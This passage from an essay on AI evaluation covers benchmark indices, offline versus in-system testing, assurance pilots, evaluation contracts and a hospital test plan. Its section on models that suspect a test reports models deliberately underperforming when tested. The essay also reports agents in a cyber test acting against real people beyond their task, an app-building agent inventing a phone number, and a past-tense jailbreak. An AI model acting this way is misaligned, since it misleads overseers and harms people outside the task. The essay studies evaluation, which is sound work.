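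### Second place with a 59% guessing rate

A model can rank near the top of an overall index despite a serious weakness. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in its Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on the firm's test of factual knowledge.

This rate covers only the questions the model could not answer correctly. On those, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions. That error rate would probably disqualify a hospital assistant that answers doctors' questions about drugs.

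GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% hardly affects its index score, because Artificial Analysis gives the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. The model loses 0.05 × 59 ≈ 3 points out of 100 compared with one that never guessed. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), its predecessor's rate was 51%. If the two figures are comparable, the eight-point increase lowered the newer model's index score by 0.4 points, while its overall score rose by five.

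A ranking by hallucination rate alone would be no better. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve that by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however many there are. The hospital needs a minimum for accuracy as well as a maximum for guessing.

Anything an index leaves out has a weight of zero. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index measures fairness or privacy, and the firm launched a separate Safety Index on December 1, 2026 to measure how well models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Some qualities may be hard to include in any index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative and that the model is bad at working out what users want. This is one commentator's reading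 of users' comments, so it is much weaker evidence than a benchmark, but it concerns something the benchmarks don't directly measure.

Changing the tests in an index can change a model's rank, just as changing the weights can. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* ranks GPT-6 Astra eighth of 202, with a score of 61, under version 4.1.1 of the index. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on September 4, ranked it second, behind Claude Fable 5.1. By September 9, under version 4.3, the two were tied for first with 53. The model itself had not changed, but the list of 202 probably counts different effort settings of one model separately, which would make the climb smaller than it looks.

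The firm had good reasons for the revisions. It dropped a science exam because the best models had stopped differing on it, and it doubled the share of private tests to 40% so that developers could not train on the questions. Version 4.3 then added two tests that GPT-6 Astra happened to lead.

Two models with the same overall score can still differ in strengths and price. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 points, but Claude Fable 5.1 was better at long office projects and GPT-6 Astra was better at work in a command-line terminal. A task cost $7.63 on average with Claude Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra. A different index, from the research group Epoch AI, separates the two models, but its overall score also doesn't show where each is stronger. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads 166 to 164 overall but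 trails 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### One score or a set of minimums

The best argument for a single score is that anyone choosing a model has to weigh properties against each other anyway. A hospital that picks a model after looking at nine numbers has done this, even if it never wrote the weights down. Publishing the weights lets others criticize them, which they can't do with a committee's general impression. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not fit every use but considers it the most useful summary of language models available.

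A single score is also fairly dependable for drawing up a shortlist. Broad tiers remained when *aiXamine* used random weights, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that rankings stayed largely consistent after a minor revision of its index in August. Someone choosing among hundreds of models can safely use such an index to discard most of them if it covers what they care about.

The hospital has to accept or reject a particular classifier, and a ranking can't settle that, because one candidate always comes first even if all of them are unacceptable. An average also lets the vendor make up for a privacy failure with higher accuracy, although the patients whose records leak gain nothing from that accuracy. I think minimum thresholds suit this decision better, at least for properties whose failure harms people who don't share in the gains.

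Thresholds have drawbacks too. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to draft reports and requires at least 70 on both hallucination and privacy, as *aiXamine* measures them. The three models with the highest averages all fail on privacy. Gemma4-31B scores 69.6 and GPT-5 mini 69.4, and such small shortfalls could easily be due to chance, since the privacy score comes from four tests of 196 to 600 items each. If the hospital requires at least 70 on all nine properties, only one of the top 20 models passes (Gemma4-26B-A4B, fifth by average), and none passes if the minimum is raised to 71.

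A sharp cut-off therefore needs its own justification, such as a legal duty, the performance of the current system or an estimate of the harm from a failure. The hospital should also set the cut-off before seeing the results, because it is easy to justify lowering it from 70 to 69 once a favourite model has scored 69.4. If a result is too close to call, it is better to run more test cases than to change the cut-off.

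Minimums and weighted averages work well together. Six of the top 20 models meet the minimums for hallucination and privacy, and a weighted average can then rank them. With equal weights, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first with 80.0, ahead of Gemma4-26B-A4B with 78.9 and GPT-4o with 78.0. GPT-4o overtakes Claude Haiku 4.5 once privacy gets more than about 23.5% of the weight. The hospital can then limit its debate to how much extra privacy matters when both models already protect it well enough.

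A minimum also has to apply at the right level of detail, because each property's score is itself an average. *aiXamine* divides many of its tests into categories, such as types of jailbreak. For jailbreak robustness, a model's best and worst categories within a test differed by 47 points on average. A model's average score could pass a minimum of 70 even if one type of attack succeeded more than half the time. The hospital should apply the minimum to the worst category's score for properties that someone may attack on purpose.

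## Testing the model inside its application

A classifier that meets every minimum on a test set still has to work with the hospital's scanners, reading list and radiologists. Premise (5) is that a system's behaviour does not follow from its model's scores. The English trial of chest X-ray software is one reason to believe this. Moving suspicious scans up the reading list led to faster reports but not to earlier CT scans.

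Isolated testing feeds a model stored inputs and scores each output, while in-system testing runs the model inside its application and checks what the application does. Self-driving car researchers, who have compared the two most directly, call them offline and online testing.

### Errors that change the next input

When a network steers a car, each output moves the car and so changes the next camera image. Suppose a network makes a small error that pushes the car 2 cm to the right at every step. Let xₜ be the car's distance in centimetres from the centre of the lane after t steps. Then

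xₜ₊₁ = c · xₜ + 2,

where c depends on how the network reacts to the view from off centre. If it steers back by a tenth of the distance at each step, c is 0.9. If it doesn't react at all, c is 1. If the unfamiliar view makes its steering worse, c might be 1.05. These are the resulting distances:

| Reaction to being off centre | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
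| Steers back (c = 0.9) | 13 cm | 19 cm | 20 cm |
| None (c = 1) | 20 cm | 50 cm | 100 cm |
| Steers worse (c = 1.05) | 25 cm | 95 cm | 419 cm |

With c = 0.9, the car never gets further than 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 cm from the centre, because the correction grows until it equals the error. With c = 1.05, the car ends up in another lane. An isolated test using images from a car in the centre of the lane would give all three networks the same score, since each makes the same 2 cm error there.

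Errors can also cancel without any correction. If each push is equally likely to go left or right and c is 1, the typical distance after 50 steps is 2 × √50 ≈ 14 cm, compared with 100 cm when every push goes the same way. The average error size is again 2 cm in both cases.

Language models have a similar loop, because their earlier answers in a conversation become part of their later input. If an assistant drafts a radiology report that puts a shadow in the wrong lung, its later answers may build on the mistake unless a radiologist corrects it.

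### The driving studies of 2019 to 2021

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between offline and online test results for two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, that turn camera images into steering angles. Both networks came from a public contest in 2016 and could not brake or accelerate, so the results are dated and a poor guide to today's driverless cars.

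For each of 50 random driving scenarios, a simulator produced a series of images labelled with the correct steering angles. In the isolated test, the network predicted an angle for each image and failed if its average error was 2.5° or more. In the in-system test, the network steered a simulated car, so its predictions affected the images it received next. It failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane, which the researchers treated as a safety violation.

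The isolated test missed 22 of Autumn's 46 violations and 17 of Chauffeur's 41. It raised no false alarms, because every scenario with a large average error in isolation also led to a violation.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a third network, Komanda. This time the comparison used 90 scenarios, enough to cover every pair of values of 32 factors such as weather and road type.

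| Network | Violations in 90 runs | Violations the isolated test missed | False alarms in the isolated test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

Overall, the isolated test missed 150 of 224 violations, or 67%. For Chauffeur, the share of missed violations rose from 41% in the first study to 79% in the second, so this share depends on the scenarios even for a single network.

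In one scenario, the network's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The calculation the researchers used to match their two thresholds helps explain such cases. At 30 km/h, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, so if it points 2.5° off course, it drifts 22.5 × sin 2.5° ≈ 0.98 metres. A constant error of 1° causes the same drift in about seven seconds but passes the isolated test. The researchers report that halving the threshold to 1.25° did not change their main findings. However, no threshold on the average size of the errors can reliably predict drift, because the average leaves out how long the errors last in one direction.

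These networks also drove badly, which limits the conclusions. The cars strayed in 83% of all runs and in 77% of the runs that passed the isolated test, so a pass was almost no evidence of safe driving. A failure was more informative, since 74 of the 76 scenarios with large isolated errors led to violations. The 2021 study's abstract says that large errors "always" led to violations, but its results include two runs that stayed just inside the limit. The researchers attribute both to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough.

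Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions under which a tester could trust the isolated results and skip the simulator. They ran more than 700 scenarios over about 350 hours of simulation, but none of the rules they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests agreed 5% of the time for Autumn and 55% of the time for Chauffeur, which tended to steer badly on curves in both tests.

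They found that simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones for Autumn and Komanda, but less so for Chauffeur. When they matched simulated drives with similar stretches of real video, the average errors differed by less than 2.5° in about 96% of pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. In all the other Chauffeur pairs, the error was larger on the simulated images, so tests in the simulator may overestimate how often Chauffeur would leave its lane on a real road.

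*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) extended the comparison from a simulated car to a physical one at one-sixteenth scale. Three networks produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles in the two settings, yet the cars followed noticeably different paths. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car, whereas deliberate attacks on the images were more effective in the simulator. A tester who relied on the simulator would therefore have overestimated the risk from attacks and underestimated the risk from corrupted images. The simulator was still useful for choosing tests, because the networks' uncertainty in simulation could be used to halve the number of physical runs.

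All of these findings concern networks whose outputs feed back into their inputs. Ul Haq and colleagues expect isolated testing to be enough for software that only warns the driver, since its errors can't steer the car. The hospital classifier's sensitivity in an isolated test should likewise carry over to daily use if the scans, settings and version are the same, because a flag on one scan doesn't alter the next scan. For this classifier, premise (5) applies mainly to what people do with the flags.

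### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Some of the best evidence on how organisations test language models inside real applications comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the pilot in 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were already live, though seven of those were only in beta or available to selected users. The rules required an outside firm to test the application itself, not just the underlying model.

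The firms tested ten applications with simulation, generating realistic or unusual situations to see how the application responded. They tested nine with data specific to the application and seven with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. The foundation's chart also has a bar for five applications that appears to represent benchmarks but is mislabeled.

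The testing of Changi Airport's chatbot shows why a standard benchmark often doesn't help. One measure was false refusals, the share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered, given its task and the airport's documents. Nobody can measure this by testing the model alone, because refusing to discuss flight times would be wrong at an airport but might be right at a bank. To find unusual cases, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent typical users, then used people's ideas and a language model to write many questions.

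Most firms ran only a few hundred test cases in the time available. Many pairs of organisations needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks. Test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Testers had trouble getting repeatable results for three of the applications.

A few hundred cases can reveal common faults but not rare ones. Catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 random prompts per type of risk. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Simulation can do better than random prompts only if its designers guess correctly where the failures are.

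The pilot is good evidence of how firms test applications and what they find difficult. But the organisers did not ask for the test results, so it does not show how reliable the applications were. It also does not show how many faults a test of the models alone would have missed, which the driving studies measured.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, which began on July 7, 2025. According to the OECD's entry on it, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each project lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The programme again concentrates on applications, and the risks it lists include a lack of human oversight and effects on health and safety. The entry contains no findings about how well the applications performed, so the sandbox has not yet added much evidence for premise (5).

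### Tests between the steps

Many applications have several steps. During an in-system test, a tester with enough access can check what passes from one step to the next, rather than testing the application only as a whole.

In the Singapore pilot, Changi General Hospital's application extracted key facts from patients' medical reports and used a medical guideline to recommend follow-up. The first test compared the final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm Softserve then added two checks. One compared the extracted facts with the correct ones, and the other ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to find which recommendation they implied.

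Together, the checks help to locate a fault:

| Extracted facts | Recommendation they imply | Final recommendation | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The last step misapplied the guideline |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The extraction step misread the report |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The misreading happened not to matter |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Two errors cancelled |

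Suppose a patient has two polyps, the application extracts only one, and the guideline recommends the same follow-up for either number. A test of the final recommendation would count this as a success, although the same misreading could change another patient's treatment. Softserve's extra checks used ordinary scripts, which also reduced the testers' reliance on model judges. Such judges can miss similar errors. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could still score well.

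In another project, the testing firm QuantPi examined the search step of an assistant for investment research. One of its measures was the mean reciprocal rank,

MRR = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the position of the first relevant document in the search results for question i. If the relevant documents for three questions are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. A low score suggests that the developers should fix the search before they pay for a better language model, which can't use a document it never receives.

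Access is the main obstacle to such tests. For four of the 17 applications, the testers lacked detailed records of what happened between the steps.

### Developer interface or public product

Testers and developers may also disagree about which system a test covered. Suppose the hospital asks a chatbot 300 questions about drugs through the developer interface, or API, and gets wrong answers to 10% of them. The developer could object that doctors will use the public product, which may add instructions, search and safeguards that the API leaves out.

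A claim about what doctors see needs a test of the product they use, so it would be reasonable to object to a test run only through the API. The API is the right place to test claims about what other companies get when they build their own products on the model. The best way to settle such a dispute is to ask the same questions through both the product and the API and compare the answers one by one. Both tests should happen on the same day, because products change.

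### The evaluation gap

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the wider problem in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI guided by more than 100 experts. They use "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

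Better tests before release could close part of this gap. The fault in the warmer models existed before anyone used them, so a tester could find it by playing a user who is upset or mistaken. A hospital that adds "be friendly and reassuring" to an assistant's instructions should repeat its accuracy tests with that wording, since the change in tone might also affect accuracy.

Other failures are harder to anticipate, whether the tester examines the model or the whole application. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training, which is easy to test once someone has thought of it. Testing the model inside its application makes the conditions more realistic, but people still have to choose those conditions and can overlook some, as the hospital's staff did when they left chest drains off their list.

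### Models that suspect a test

Tests can also fail to predict behaviour if a model acts differently when it appears to be in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have deliberately underperformed.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. To find out whether the suspicion matters, researchers would need to compare the model's behaviour with and without it. They would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so as often as in testing, its good behaviour in tests may carry over. If it almost never does, a perfect test record is weaker evidence, and the developer has to rely more on monitoring after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the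 properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

The hospital's X-ray classifier doesn't have this problem in any obvious form, because it receives only a scan. An assistant that reads patients' notes and sends messages might have it, because tidy records and made-up names could reveal the test. Testing the assistant with realistic records inside a copy of the hospital's software would give better evidence.

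But more realism can make a test dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. By October 1, 2026, it had resumed most of its testing.

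### What isolated tests do better

Someone who accepts premise (5) might conclude that testers should abandon isolated tests and examine only complete systems. There are good reasons not to.

In-system tests are slow. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about half an hour of simulation per scenario, whereas an isolated test only has to run the network on stored images. They concluded that isolated results could not reduce the amount of simulation needed, but their figures suggest an exception for testers who only want to find dangerous scenarios. These testers could skip the simulator for the 76 scenarios that failed in isolation, which would save 28% of the runs but wrongly count two safe scenarios as dangerous. The saving might be smaller for a better driving network, because the cars in this study strayed in most scenarios.

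Testing only the complete system can also miss a serious weakness in one of its parts. Suppose the model in a hospital's assistant reveals a patient's name in response to 20% of hostile requests, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. If the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's, the system leaks a name in response to 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of hostile requests. A tester who sent the system a hundred such requests would see no leaks 37% of the time. Sending a hundred to the model alone would produce about 20 leaks, and the hospital would learn how much its patients' privacy depends on the filter.

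The multiplication is only safe if the mistakes are independent. An attacker may find a wording that defeats both the model and the filter, such as asking for the name one letter at a time, in which case the true rate for that attack could be close to 100%. Testing each part alone would miss this. The hospital needs to test the parts separately to measure each one, and together to check that they fail independently.

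It is also hard to identify the cause of a failure from an in-system test. When a simulated car leaves its lane, the reason could be one badly wrong steering angle, many small errors or a flaw in the simulator. For language models, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly treats tests of separate abilities as a way to explain failures and improve the model, and end-to-end tests as a way to decide whether to deploy it.

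So premise (5) holds, most strongly for systems whose outputs change their later inputs. This means testers can't infer the system's behaviour from the model's scores alone. Those scores are still useful, because a bad score can be enough to reject a model and can help explain what went wrong.

### One long task, studied closely

Some researchers have tried to limit the cost of in-system tests for agents by running very few of them and studying each in detail. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this kind of test an "open-world evaluation" in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Typically, an agent works on one long task in a real setting, people may help when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the record of its actions instead of relying on a single score.

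In their own test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in the App Store. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since overtaken. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People had to step in five times. The researchers attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which lost track of login details it had already received. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

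The record of the agent's actions shows that when Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that checked only whether Apple approved the app would have missed both faults.

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being tested. They argue that this matters less for a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. It might matter more for the invented phone number. The researchers had said they would count avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged the agent to make up a number.

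They also acknowledge that such tests are hard to repeat, can't reliably rank models and require experts to judge the results. Even careful readers may miss something in a long record. A single success also provides little evidence about reliability. One success in one attempt gives a 95% lower confidence bound of just 5% on the true success rate, because an agent with that rate would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

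A hospital could still use the method before it lets an assistant draft reports. Its staff could follow one complicated case from the first scan to the final report and review each step the assistant took. They might discover a fault that nobody had thought to test for, such as an invented measurement, and then write a larger test to measure how often it occurs.

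## What comprehensive testing would require

No finite set of tests can cover everything a model might do, so a critic could call "comprehensive testing" meaningless. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection to benchmarks for general ability. Its title refers to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The rooms follow no system (one is just for carrots), and a final door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

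Their main examples are similarly haphazard. GLUE, a test of "general" language understanding, takes its tasks from 30 proposals collected by informally asking colleagues. In ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues don't think larger benchmarks would solve the problem.

The objection also applies to integrated testing tools. A fairness module would make AI-Compass more useful, but the tool would still not cover properties and conditions that nobody had listed.

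Testing can be complete relative to a stated claim. If a hospital names one system, one use and a list of hazards, the number of things to test is finite, and an outsider can check that every hazard has a test. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as audits, adversarial testing and separate results for each group.

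Under this reply, "complete" no longer means "safe", because the hospital may test every hazard on its list but have left chest drains off it. A vendor can also make complete testing easier by narrowing the claim, for instance to clear images of standing patients, but this helps only if the hospital uses the classifier on nothing else. A hospital with different X-ray machines needs its own claim.

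### Evaluation contracts

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, propose that evaluators write a specification, which they call an "evaluation contract", before interpreting any data. The evaluator starts with the claim or decision and works out what evidence it needs, rather than starting with the data already available. The contract has five parts, and each guards against one kind of mismatch. The hospital examples here are invented.

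| What the evaluator specifies | A mistake this prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The ability in question, and an outcome that represents it | Treating a fall in radiologists' complaints as a fall in missed scans |
| The number of opportunities to fail | Comparing 30 missed scans at a small hospital with 30 at a large one |
| The people and conditions the claim covers | Applying results from adults to children |
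| How staff detect and record failures | Trusting a low count from a hospital that logs only the misses that harmed someone |
| Who holds the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they are | Accepting a comparison with a weak rival that the vendor picked |

Lin and colleagues use self-driving cars as their case study. Companies testing such cars in California had to report how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged. But they chose their own routes, so a low disengagement rate could mean a good car or easy roads. Federal crash reports don't include the mileage needed to turn counts into rates. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo did include mileage and a comparison with human drivers, but it relied on the company's involvement. Lin and colleagues argue that the people with the best data often have a stake in the result, and they recommend open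 methods and outside replication where possible, rather than excluding the company.

The hospital faces the same tension, since the vendor has the weights and the list of training patients.

Lin and colleagues describe the contract as conceptual and leave working protocols to future research, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions. They also designed it to compare deployed systems, whereas the hospital has to decide whether one classifier is good enough, which they think calls for a safety case. Still, all five questions are worth asking about a single product.

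### Evaluation Cards

A buyer who knows what evidence to look for must still check whether the published results contain it. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that collects results from many sources and marks what is missing. The software first matches different names for the same model or benchmark, then traces each score through up to five levels. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one 500-question version of that test, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

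Four signals accompany the scores:

- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the basic settings someone would need to rerun the test.
- Completeness: how many of 28 documentation fields have an entry.
- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between setups or between reporters.

The cards give no grades and set no pass mark. Policymakers can read a plain-language summary, and researchers can open a more technical view.

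The cards, unlike the evaluation contract, are already in use and cover 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. Of the results that the tool tracks separately, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The median benchmark had entries for 10.7% of documentation fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all scores came from one party, so readers had no independent score for comparison.

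These numbers measure only what reached the database, so a setting that a developer published somewhere the software didn't look would count as missing. The disagreement rate also depends on the denominator. Scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of the 181 groups where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, but in 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter. The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance.

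Reuel and colleagues report favourable comments from people they interviewed, but they have not yet studied usability systematically. The completeness score measures only whether documentation exists, not how good the test was. The hospital could ask its vendor for results in this format and use the empty fields to decide what to ask next.

### Assurance arguments

An assurance argument, or assurance case, is meant to combine the evidence into a decision, which neither a contract nor a card does. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. A top claim rests on smaller claims, and the smallest rest directly on evidence such as test results. Engineers use such arguments in aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare. If the top claim is about safety, they usually call the argument a safety case.

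*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the top claim identify the versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. The argument should also state which changes or observations require a new assessment. For the hospital, the top claim could be that the classifier is acceptable for ordering the reading list. Part of the argument would look like this:

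| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier flags at least 90% of urgent scans in every listed group | A test on labelled scans | New scans resemble the test scans |
| A missed scan is delayed but not lost | Records showing that a radiologist reads every scan | Radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before |
| Staff would notice a decline | Monthly counts of missed scans | Radiologists' reports identify the urgent scans |

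If radiologists start to skim unflagged scans, the second claim fails even though no test score has changed. A list of scores would not show that the claim depends on how carefully radiologists read those scans.

An assurance argument can also make weak evidence look strong by combining a lot of it. Suppose two tests each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if they are independent, but could both miss it up to 10% of the time if they use the same faulty labels. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work that explains why diverse evidence need not be independent.

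According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but adoption is limited and experts dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI. The update also cites research finding that even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. Without such a system, a developer can leave the argument in its safety case unchanged while the AI system fails.

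Examples outside general-purpose AI are more encouraging. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a driving system called SMIRK whose safety case includes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It also describes ACR Assess-AI, which monitors imaging software across several healthcare facilities and combines automated checks with expert review and follow-up. These examples show that people can connect a safety case or an expert review to live monitoring, but they don't establish whether doing so prevents harm.

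*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for "continuous" assurance cases, in which evidence from use can strengthen or invalidate a claim, but notes that principled rules for this still need to be developed. For example, someone has to decide in advance how many missed collapsed lungs would refute a claim of 90% sensitivity, since one would not but a hundred in a month might.

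### A test plan for the hospital

Suppose the hospital reads 12,000 chest X-rays a month. About 600 of them show something urgent, and 60 of those come from patients aged 80 or over. The nine-step plan below uses these and other invented numbers. Software can help with most of the steps but can't complete any of them alone.

| Step | What current tools can do | What needs human judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
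| Claim and configuration | Record the version and settings | What the classifier is for |
| Hazards and properties | Search scans for unusual features | What could go wrong, and for whom |
| Access | Very little | What to demand from the vendor |
| Shared version and data record | Nearly all of it | Whether entries such as patient groups are right |
| Tests and sample sizes | Alter images, run attacks, calculate rates | Labels, new attacks, whether altered images are still fair tests |
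| Minimums | Calculate the chance of passing | How much harm is acceptable |
| Trial in use | Choose days at random, record times | Whether the benefit justifies the risk |
| Monitoring | Count misses and raise alarms | Why they happened, and whether to withdraw |
| Re-testing | Rerun stored tests | Whether it is safe to skip any |

The hospital starts by writing its claim: "Version 3.1 of the classifier, with a cut-off of 0.6, flags at least 90% of urgent scans in every listed patient group and at most 10% of other scans. Staff use it only to reorder the reading list for adults scanned on machines A to D, and a radiologist reads every scan." The claim does not cover scans of children or scans from other machines, so the software should not reorder them.

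### Hazards, access and records

The staff then list what could go wrong, drawing on past incidents, published failures and the experience of radiologists.

| Hazard | Property | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier misses urgent scans | Accuracy | It flags 90% of urgent scans in patients under 80 |
| It misses more in certain groups | Equal performance | 90% for patients aged 80 or over, and 90% for collapsed lungs without a chest drain |
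| False alarms crowd the top of the list | Accuracy | It flags at most 10% of non-urgent scans |
| Images are blurred or dark | Stability under noise | It flags 85% of urgent scans after realistic changes |
| Someone alters a scan to hide a finding | Resistance to manipulation | The system rejects altered files |
| An outsider learns whose scans trained the model | Privacy | An attacker identifies at most 0.5% of training patients with 0.1% false alarms, and no patient reliably |
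| Doctors can't tell why a scan has a flag | Interpretability | None, because they read the whole scan anyway |
| Radiologists skim unflagged scans | A property of the system | No increase in overlooked findings |

The last hazard is easy to leave out because the claim already includes a human reader. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that human review can be a formality when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, but it cites experiments in which people often accepted wrong AI recommendations.

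The fairness minimum has to specify a measure as well as a number. Otherwise, the same data can support opposite conclusions about whether a tool is fair, as in a case that Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had unequal false positive rates for different racial groups. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration across groups. The hospital avoids such a dispute by choosing sensitivity as its measure in advance.

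No single party can run all the tests. The hospital can run most of them through the vendor's API, but an outside specialist has to run the attack and privacy tests, using the weights and the training list supplied under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor also has to keep some similar scans out of training, because obtaining them later would require retraining the model or finding new patients like the old ones. Lin and colleagues likewise advise developers in general to plan their evaluation data before deployment.

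Testers all use the same version of the model and the same cut-off, and they record any exceptions with the reason. The vendor supplies a fingerprint of the model file, which is a short code that changes if any weight changes. For every scan, testers record the patient's identity code, the groups the patient belongs to, the machine used, the label, the model's score and any alteration to the scan.

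The hospital can't check the fingerprint through the API, but it can send the same 50 scans every week. If their scores change noticeably, it should ask the vendor what happened.

### Tests and minimums

The minimum acceptable performance depends on how a model will be used. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who says that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom may want 99% or more. The hospital's minimum for false alarms likewise depends on how its reading list works.

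In a queue of 100 scans, five of them urgent, a classifier that just meets the minimums flags an average of 4.5 urgent scans and 9.5 others. These take the first 14 places, with an average position of 7.5. Unflagged scans have an average position of 57.5, compared with 50.5 in an unsorted list, so an urgent scan that the classifier misses falls only seven places on average. If the classifier flagged 30% of non-urgent scans, the average position would be 17 for flagged scans and 67 for missed urgent ones.

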